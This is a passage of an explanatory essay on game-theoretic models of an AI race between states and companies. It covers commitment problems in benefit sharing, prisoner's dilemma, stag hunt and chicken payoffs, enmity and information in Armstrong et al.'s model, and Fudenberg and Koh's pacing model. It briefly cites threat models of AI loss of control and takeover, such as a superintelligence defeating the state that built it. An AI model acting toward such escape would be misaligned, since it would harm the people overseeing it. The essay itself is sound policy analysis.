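The leader could instead try to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But if it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If it pays in instalments, the laggard falls further behind while it waits. Suppose the laggard could still catch up if it resumed racing within the next three years, but not later. The leader would have no reason to pay in the fourth year, so the laggard would start racing in the third. The leader would expect this and refuse to pay in the third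 year, which makes the second year the last one in which the laggard could expect any money. The same reasoning rules out payment in the second year and the first, so the deal never starts. Cash might still work if discoveries came so slowly that the payments would last for a very long time.

Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap does not widen. The laggard can threaten to resume racing as credibly in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to share. The leader's promise is believable because its help keeps the rival close behind, even though this looks like a drawback for the leader.

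Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. As before, the winner gets 10 and the loser −10. If the laggard races, it gains 1 point from other benefits of its research, whether or not it wins, and the leader loses 1 point through accidents that research causes. If the two make a deal, the leader is certain to win but shares knowledge, so the laggard gains 6 points and the leader loses 3.

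| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: race or deal | Leader: race or deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (small gap) | −1 or −4 | 1 or 7 | Laggard refuses |
| 20% (medium gap) | −5 or −4 | 5 or 7 | Both accept |
| 5% (large gap) | −8 or −4 | 8 or 7 | Leader refuses |

With these numbers, both states accept the deal only if the laggard's chance of winning is between 10 and 25 percent. If the gap is smaller than that range implies, the laggard's chance is too good to give up, and if it is larger, the leader will almost certainly win anyway and sees no point in sharing. A leader that is far ahead could offer less knowledge, but the gap would grow, and the deal would start to have the same problem as cash.

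Lower stakes do not necessarily make sharing more likely. If victory were worth only 2 and defeat −2, the leader would do worse by sharing than by racing against any laggard with less than an even chance of winning. A very large loss from defeat can also rule out a deal. If defeat were worth −50 to the laggard instead of −10, it would accept only if its chance of winning was below about 8 percent, while the leader would still offer the deal only if that chance was above 10 percent. If China feared an American monopoly that much, perhaps no plausible amount of shared knowledge would be enough to secure a deal.

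The leader and the laggard don't need to watch each other perfectly. A laggard that does secret research risks losing the knowledge the leader shares, and an accident could expose the research. The leader might hide some discoveries, but the two can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing, and the laggard can easily see whether anything arrives.

The bargain would be harder to apply to the United States and China. Chinese companies already learn a lot from published research, from distillation and perhaps from spying, so older American knowledge may not be worth much to them. The two governments would also have to find knowledge that was valuable but did not help the laggard build superintelligence in secret. Nuclear negotiators had the same difficulty, since reactor technology could help a country build bombs, but they could measure quantities of plutonium. The American government could not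 easily promise to hand over discoveries that belong to private companies.

A deeper problem is that the deal protects the laggard only until the leader makes the breakthrough. After that, the laggard can no longer threaten to win the race, and the leader has no more reason to share than Reagan's successors would have had. The laggard keeps what it has already received, so it should count only on that.

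### Proposals to share AI's benefits

Current proposals run into the commitment problem in different ways. Leopold Aschenbrenner's offer to China, described earlier, would come only once the United States was sure to win, so China would have to rely on American goodwill under every president from then on. The United States could make the offer more credible by starting to share much earlier, when China could still respond if the sharing stopped.

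Clare, Manning and Dennis divide benefit sharing into resources, access and profits, and a leading state can take back some of these more easily than others. A share of future profits is only a promise until the money arrives. Access to a hosted model is useful immediately, but the owner can end it quickly. Resources such as chips are harder to take back once they are in another country, unless the leading state has fitted the chips with remote off-switches, which would make the recipient less willing to depend on them.

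China has also offered to share technology. A spokesperson for its Ministry of Commerce said that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025, would find it easier to get the technology they needed for joint projects and training. This could help poorer countries a great deal. But the arrangement depends on export licences that China controls, and most of the countries likely to benefit could do little if China withdrew them. These countries can rely more on the open weights they have already downloaded.

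The weak point of a joint international project such as MAGIC is that its computers have to be located in some country. If the project built superintelligence in Nevada or Guizhou, the US or Chinese government could send in troops and keep the system. Members might reduce this danger by splitting the hardware between countries so that nobody could run the system alone, though this would probably make training slower and more expensive.

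The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, proposes that nobody build it for now. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while people everywhere kept access to today's safe applications. With no winner, countries wouldn't have to rely on a winner's promise to share. But the United States and China would each have to believe that the other wasn't secretly building superintelligence, and MIRI acknowledges that they don't trust each other. A country that kept to the agreement while its rival cheated could end up having given up the race with no claim on what the rival had built.

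## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

How much a government should worry that a rival will cheat depends on what a state gains by racing alone, what it loses by holding back alone, and how much danger each racer adds. Small changes in these payoffs can change which game the rivals are in, and diplomacy that works in one game can fail in another.

### Four games from one set of numbers

Take the earlier example again, with +10 for victory, −10 for defeat, +4 for mutual restraint, and a 30 percent chance of disaster if both states race. If only one races, it has less reason to hurry, so the chance of disaster is 15 percent, and otherwise it wins. If a disaster costs each state L, a state expects

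- 8.5 − 0.15L from racing alone,
- −8.5 − 0.15L from holding back while its rival races,
- −0.3L from a mutual race.

At L = 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists the first state's payoff first.

| L = 20 | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 4, 4 | −11.5, 5.5 |
| First state races | 5.5, −11.5 | −6, −6 |

Racing pays better whatever the rival does, so both race and get −6, although both could have had 4.

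At L = 40, the game is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

| L = 40 | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 4, 4 | −14.5, 2.5 |
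| First state races | 2.5, −14.5 | −12, −12 |

Racing against a restrained rival now brings only 2.5, so neither state wants to break mutual restraint. But if one races, the other still does better by racing too, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria.

At L = 60, restraint is best whatever the other state does.

| L = 60 | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
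| First state holds back | 4, 4 | −17.5, −0.5 |
| First state races | −0.5, −17.5 | −18, −18 |

Even a state whose rival is racing does slightly better by staying out, because the danger it would add outweighs its chance of winning. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at L = 30, and staying out becomes the dominant strategy at about L = 57.

In chicken, each side wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. This game can arise when losing is less bad. In the next table, the loser's payoff is 0 and L is 25.

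| L = 25, defeat = 0 | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 4, 4 | −3.75, 4.75 |
| First state races | 4.75, −3.75 | −4, −4 |

A state whose rival is racing would now rather lose the race than join it and double the chance of disaster. The game can be chicken only if the loser values defeat at more than −2. Even if the loser values defeat at 0, L must be between about 23 and 30.

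Sharing by the winner can therefore change the game. Suppose L is 20 again, but the winner must share 3 of its 10 points, which raises the loser's payoff to +2 as before. A state then gets 2.95 if it races alone, −1.3 if it holds back alone and −2.85 if both race. Restraint becomes the dominant strategy, although AI is as dangerous as it was in the prisoner's dilemma. The sharing would have to be binding because of the commitment problem.

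### What each game asks of diplomacy

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race even if it were certain that the other would not, so governments have to change the payoffs as well as reassure each other. At L = 20, a lone racer gains 1.5 points by breaking a mutual pause, so a penalty of more than 1.5 points would remove that gain. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which the two states would still need to trust each other.

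In a stag hunt with L = 40, a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 62.5 percent. This threshold is about 81 percent at L = 35 and only 25 percent at L = 50, so the more both states fear a disaster, the less they need to trust each other. One state can also help by stopping first, if the other can verify that it has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other state would take advantage by continuing to race.

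In the chicken example, by contrast, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to race. Each government therefore has a reason to look committed to racing, perhaps by announcing a huge programme or refusing to talk. If both then race, they get the worst joint result. Inspections alone could do harm, because proof that its rival has stopped gives a state a reason to race. Negotiators would need penalties for racing, or an agreement about which side holds back and what it receives in return.

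If restraint is the dominant strategy, governments need only understand the danger.

### The dispute over which game it is

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that the state controlling it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on which state controls it, and that a rival is racing or probably will. They represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

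The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's defence of racing. Ash thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using and can fire back with if attacked. If building a superintelligence already amounts to using it, a country that held back from building one would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

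The post replies that the required chance of doom depends on how bad doom is compared with how good victory is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, victory W and doom −D, and the chance of doom is q. Racing against a restrained rival is better than restraint only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or equivalently if q is below W/(W + D). If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 10 percent chance of doom. If doom is 99 times as bad, it becomes one at 1 percent.

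How bad it is to lose doesn't affect this threshold, because a state whose rival is holding back won't lose. But it does affect how much the states need to trust each other. If defeat were worth −20 rather than −10 in the L = 40 table, the game would still be a stag hunt, but each state would have to be more than 83 percent confident that the other would hold back. Ash's fear of defeat is therefore a reason to demand strong reassurance, but not to call the game a prisoner's dilemma.

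Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country at the baseline pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerated rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

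(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game, here a stag hunt, if c is larger. If A is 12, B is 2 and x is 20 percent, for example, accelerating is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points to a country, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 3. Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues do not argue that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. They think it will be one as long as the United States and China both believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

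They consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, in their model, it would require something odd, such as the slower country being more likely to win. But this result depends on their assumption that one accelerating country creates as much risk as two. They acknowledge that the game could change if the second country added to the risk, and their model can produce chicken if the second country adds more risk than the first.

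Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff they first assigned to a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of dangers such as AI takeover and preventive war. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a state might need a very large lead to dominate others. For example, AI at capability level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15, but not one just behind it. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

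With those numbers, a state still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Their case for restraint therefore needs more than these payoffs, and they add two arguments: cooperation has extra benefits, and a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They leave out the possibility that extinction is worse than domination by a rival, though including it would strengthen their case. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

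### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they make racing self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments are rational, understand this advantage and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions.

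The first is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres before the project was finished. The leading state could avoid this danger if its rival didn't understand superintelligence, but then there would be no rival to race against. It could try to hide the project, but that would be hard at the necessary scale. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but this would mean a very close race with no time to spare for safety. Spying adds to the problem, because the leader has to protect its secrets to keep its lead, but doing so gives its rival more reason to attack.

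The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it. To give that state a decisive advantage, its AI would probably have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and safety researchers would struggle to keep up as well. The third danger is concentration of power. The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army, so winning the race could end democracy in the United States.

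Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), they argue that the worse a race would be, the more states can tolerate imperfect verification.

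This is often true, but a large gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race does not guarantee it. At L = 40 the gap is 16 points, and a state still needs 62.5 percent confidence that its rival will hold back. The confidence required depends on how much a state gives up by racing against a restrained rival, compared with how much it loses by holding back against one that races. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, the first amount is 8 and the second is 1.

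Their conclusion also depends on how likely disaster is. They describe a government that considers domination by China as bad as losing control of AI. If it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control by building superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China would build it otherwise, they expect it would go ahead. In the worked example, a disaster no worse than defeat would mean L = 10, and racing alone would then have to carry more than a 30 percent chance of disaster to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The three dangers might add up to that much, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A smaller risk would deter a government that thought extinction much worse than defeat.

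### Whether a race already under way changes the answer

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster won't stop states once they are racing. If a disaster would harm both sides equally, and holding back wouldn't make it less likely, each side expects the same harm from disaster whether it deploys AGI or holds back, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. Each side then deploys to avoid coming second, even if it expects the result to be bad. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that a larger disaster widens the region.

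Suppose the chance of disaster in the worked example were 30 percent whether one state raced or both did. A state facing a racing rival would then expect −0.3L from joining and −0.3L − 7 from holding back, so joining would be better by 7 however large L was. In the original tables, the second racer adds another 15 percentage points of risk, so L does not cancel out, and at L = 60 the second state does better by holding back.

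The disagreement is therefore largely about how much danger a second racer adds. Tan's conclusion follows if the rival's project would be just as reckless without competition, but if competition makes both projects hurry, a state can make itself safer by staying out. The second seems more likely in a close race, but even then a government might not think the lower risk was worth the likely defeat.

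Tan contrasts this argument with the model by Abraham and colleagues, which covers the choice before a race begins. The two findings are compatible in a stag hunt, where it is best to show restraint if the rival does and to race otherwise. One of Tan's proposed remedies is sharing the prize, which lowers the reward for deploying first, much as binding sharing did at L = 20.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Root finds that powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse, but that accumulating risks to both countries could create conditions for cooperation.

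### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard that each decide whether to race or pause. Their results depend on four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
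- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, is how bad a disaster is for both states, compared with a victory worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result harder to predict from the capability gap.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing gives a state an advantage over one that pauses, but there is a 15 percent chance of disaster if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins.

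A state whose rival pauses should also pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))r − 1,

where r is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival races, the state should pause only if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)r − 1.

These thresholds produce four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, only a mutual pause is stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The next table applies the formulas to two equally capable states.

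| | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

Greater uncertainty and a smaller winner's advantage both make a pause easier to sustain. With W at 1, safe defeat is worth 0, so C = 1.6 means that the gap in value between safe defeat and disaster is 1.6 times the gap between victory and safe defeat. A government that considered defeat as bad as extinction would have a C of 0 and would race.

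Subversion needs a fairly large gap between the states. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice (Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1), and that W = 1 and C = 2.

| | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 88% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 62% | 6% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
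| Leader races, laggard pauses | 97% | 15% | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Both race | 88% | 15% | 0.45 | −0.20 |

If the laggard races, the leader can give up part of its lead by pausing and still win more often than not, while cutting the chance of disaster from 15 to 6 percent. The laggard would win only 12 percent of the time if both paused, so it races, accepting some risk of disaster to raise that chance to 38 percent. With this gap between them, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

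The laggard's decision depends heavily on what it would get if it lost. If the leader shared enough to reduce W from 1 to 0.5, both states would pause at C = 2. Safety rules that the leader adopts alone may therefore encourage the laggard to race, unless the leader also makes losing less bad for the laggard.

The 15 percent risk is rather arbitrary. Roussel and colleagues draw on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for extinction in these surveys was often about 5 percent, while an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. These were estimates of how AI would turn out overall, but the figure in the model should be the extra risk that comes from racing. The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe.

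When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins. The pause is therefore slow, perfectly safe development rather than a true moratorium, and the model assigns no value to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it only makes the winner harder to predict. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why leaders and laggards behave differently than as a guide to how large C must be for a moratorium to last.

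### Two states, one decision and known payoffs

All these models simplify the players. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president has to win elections, so a policy good for the country over 20 years might be bad for the party in power. Two American laboratories could also be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other while Washington and Beijing were in a stag hunt. A government might solve the laboratories' dilemma by regulating both, but only if it was willing to slow them both down. Officials and executives may also have personal reasons to hurry. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that some might hope superintelligence would save them from ageing.

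Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to make sense under fewer conditions when more countries are racing. If the United States and China both stopped, each would still have to consider whether a third state might continue.

These models mostly treat the race as a single, simultaneous decision, although Abraham and colleagues also examine repeated choices. Real governments can observe some of what their rivals do and change course, and they can choose something between a pause and an all-out race. A state that loses may also keep building its own system, which could still cause a disaster after the winner has built a safe one.

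Governments also do not know the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks in the same way. But if one government puts the harm from a disaster at 20 and the other puts it at 40, the first races whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, races too. If the second government puts the harm at 60, it holds back and lets the first race alone. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough for mutual restraint, and may leave that government expecting to lose.

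Governments can also misjudge the danger. If the true cost is 60 but both think it is 20, they race expecting −6 each when the real expectation is −18. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Roussel and colleagues see concern growing. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the safety institutes that several governments then founded, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But concern can also fall, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A government can also pay for safety research while still believing that defeat would be worse than the risk of racing.

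## How rivalry and information affect safety in models of the race

A state that races can choose how careful to be, but the two-by-two games leave this choice out because they treat racing as a single action with a fixed risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor decide how much safety to give up for speed. In its model, hostility between rivals can lead to accidents. The model also suggests that rivals may be safer if they know less about each other, though more recent models often suggest the opposite.

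### How enmity makes a leader cut corners

In the model, several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. If that is 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

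A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The second team would then expect a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

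s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The table shows the results for a gap of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.5, for example, the second team gets 0.2 by losing to a leader with a safety of 0.4, and could get no more by overtaking it. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team would get 0.3 by losing but could get almost 0.4 by overtaking.

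A zero-sum attitude raises enmity. Suppose two states start with an enmity of 0.2, so that victory is worth 1 to each and defeat 0.8. They then begin to care about relative gains, and each subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Victory is now worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and defeat 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, while a disaster is still worth 0. Defeat is worth half as much as victory, so enmity has risen to 0.5. With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60 percent, although the technology and its material benefits haven't changed. If each state subtracts 80 percent of its rival's payoff, enmity reaches 1. If each subtracts all of it, the contest is exactly zero-sum, and a state would rather have a disaster than lose. Armstrong and colleagues mention hatred this strong but leave it out of their model.

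But enmity can arise without hatred. It equals the difference between the payoffs for victory and defeat, divided by the difference between the payoffs for victory and disaster. In the earlier worked example, with victory at 10, defeat at −10 and disaster at −20, enmity is 20/30, or about 0.67. If disaster is worth −60 instead, enmity falls to about 0.29, because defeat is then less bad relative to disaster.

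The winner can also reduce enmity by sharing. If the winner had to give up 3 of its 10 points and this raised the loser's payoff to 2, enmity would be 5/27, or about 0.19. A leader with a gap of 0.2 could then be completely safe without being overtaken. The leader's choice depends on the second team's enmity, because that determines whether the second team will try to overtake. So a leader with no enmity toward its rival may still skimp on safety if the rival dreads losing, and a binding promise to share could make the leader's own laboratories safer.

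### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger before anyone knows how capable the teams will be, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners. The table applies their formulas when teams know no capabilities, not even their own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows all teams' capabilities.

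| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the danger rises because the gap between the top two teams shrinks. With µ at 2, that gap averages 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Adding teams makes the race safer when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

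In recent models of competition between companies, market structure also affects the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that each laboratory has a stronger incentive to race when there are more laboratories, partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all.

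In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they know more. They call this the "curse of too much information". A team that knows it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing might already be well ahead and does not want to take needless risks. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. That is much less true now that companies can roughly predict how much their systems will improve with more computing power.

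Complete ignorance is therefore not a realistic option, so it is more useful to compare the last two columns. Publishing capabilities increases the danger when enmity is high or skill matters a lot, but can reduce it when both are low. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from races in which the top two teams happen to be close, and when they are private, it comes from races in which all the teams happen to be weak. With two teams, doubling a large µ roughly halves the chance of a close race but reduces the chance of two weak teams to a quarter of what it was.

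### When the better team can lose

In this first model the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, and a weaker team can be lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but have two states and make the result partly random. They call the strength of the link between score and victory decisiveness, m. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

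1/(1 + exp(−md)).

With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because dropping a precaution improves a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In a numerical example with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. The second effect is larger only if cutting corners is fairly sure to work.

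Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the history of the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important work on nuclear fission in the late 1930s, when nobody knew how to build a bomb. Estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the British and Americans were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its results secret. The German programme it was racing against was much weaker than the Americans feared. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

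The missile race of the late 1950s also shows that secrecy can do harm. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public information could also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik for all to see, the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later.

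These cases fit the model, but they test it only weakly, since Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations. The missile race was also mainly about how many missiles to build, and had little to do with how carefully anyone built them. The model doesn't include a laggard that bluffs, as Khrushchev did.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's precautions matter. This seems more realistic for AI, because a laboratory that is behind could still lose control of its system. They find that both states then take fewer precautions. Being careful still slows a state down just as much, but it reduces the overall risk less, because that risk now depends partly on its rival.

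*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can also wait to deploy a technology until they have learned how to make it safer. A laggard that is weak, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, risks deploying early only if it has caught up. So rivalry still matters when states can wait.

### Racing and pacing

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety once and cannot react to the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let competitors change speed at any time. They wrote the paper in September, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI down so that safety research and institutions can catch up. They ask when two companies would do this out of self-interest, without a government forcing them.

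Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race). Its capability grows with its speed, and greater capability raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. A safety threshold also rises, at a steady rate between 0 and 1, as researchers learn to control more capable systems. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or increases as that firm moves further above the threshold. The two firms can pace by moving up together with the threshold.

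Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm racing at full speed raises its own profits by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. Disaster becomes a risk above half of full speed, and the risk is the same at any speed above that. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year. If both pace themselves at half speed, their profits grow by 10 percent. Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, which isn't worth it if the risk of disaster is above 10 percent a year.

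A firm whose rival races regardless will suffer from the rival's progress either way, so it considers only its own progress, which adds 40 percent a year if it races and 20 percent if it paces. It does better to pace only if the risk is above 20 percent a year. This gives the three regions that Fudenberg and Koh find.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing |
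| 10% to 20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Only pacing |

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring it about alone, much as in a stag hunt.

More generally, if a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and the threshold rises at speed g, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. In the example, the cutoffs would fall to 5 and 10 percent if the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed. When the risk increases with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing equally attractive. Patience also makes pacing easier if the risk rises during a race, because a patient firm cares more about later dangers.

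Even firms that would otherwise pace keep racing if the leading firm is already far enough above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would be dangerous in the meantime. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to sustain if it starts early.

Rivalry also has a different effect here than enmity does in the first model. If a rival's progress reduced profits by 30 percent a year instead of 20, the lower cutoff would fall from 10 percent to 5, and the firms could sustain pacing at lower levels of risk. This is because they gain less from racing each other when each firm's progress mostly cancels out the other's. But a zero-sum attitude could still be dangerous, because the result depends on both firms wanting to avoid a disaster, and a government that cared only about relative gains might not want to avoid one.

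Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, and say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments should find pacing easier in one way, since they could lose citizens as well as profits, but they may also value military rank for its own sake. Nobody knows the yearly risk well enough to say which of the model's regions the two countries are in.

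### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the setup so far, each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh allow for hidden internal models by adding a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for the length of the lag. Once its rival notices and starts racing too, both move at full speed, so the rival cannot close the cheater's lead.

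Suppose that the firms in the example discount future profits at 25 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that they cannot sustain pacing if the risk is below 10 percent a year, even with a very short lag. At 11 percent, they can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than about eight months, and at 15 percent the limit rises to about four years. Above 20 percent, they can sustain pacing with any lag, because even an undetected race would not be worth the danger. Transparency therefore makes the most difference at intermediate levels of risk.

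Firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator inside the company, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They may even understate the harm from secrecy, because they assume in their model that an AI system creates no risk until the company deploys it. A company could lose control of a system that it uses only internally.

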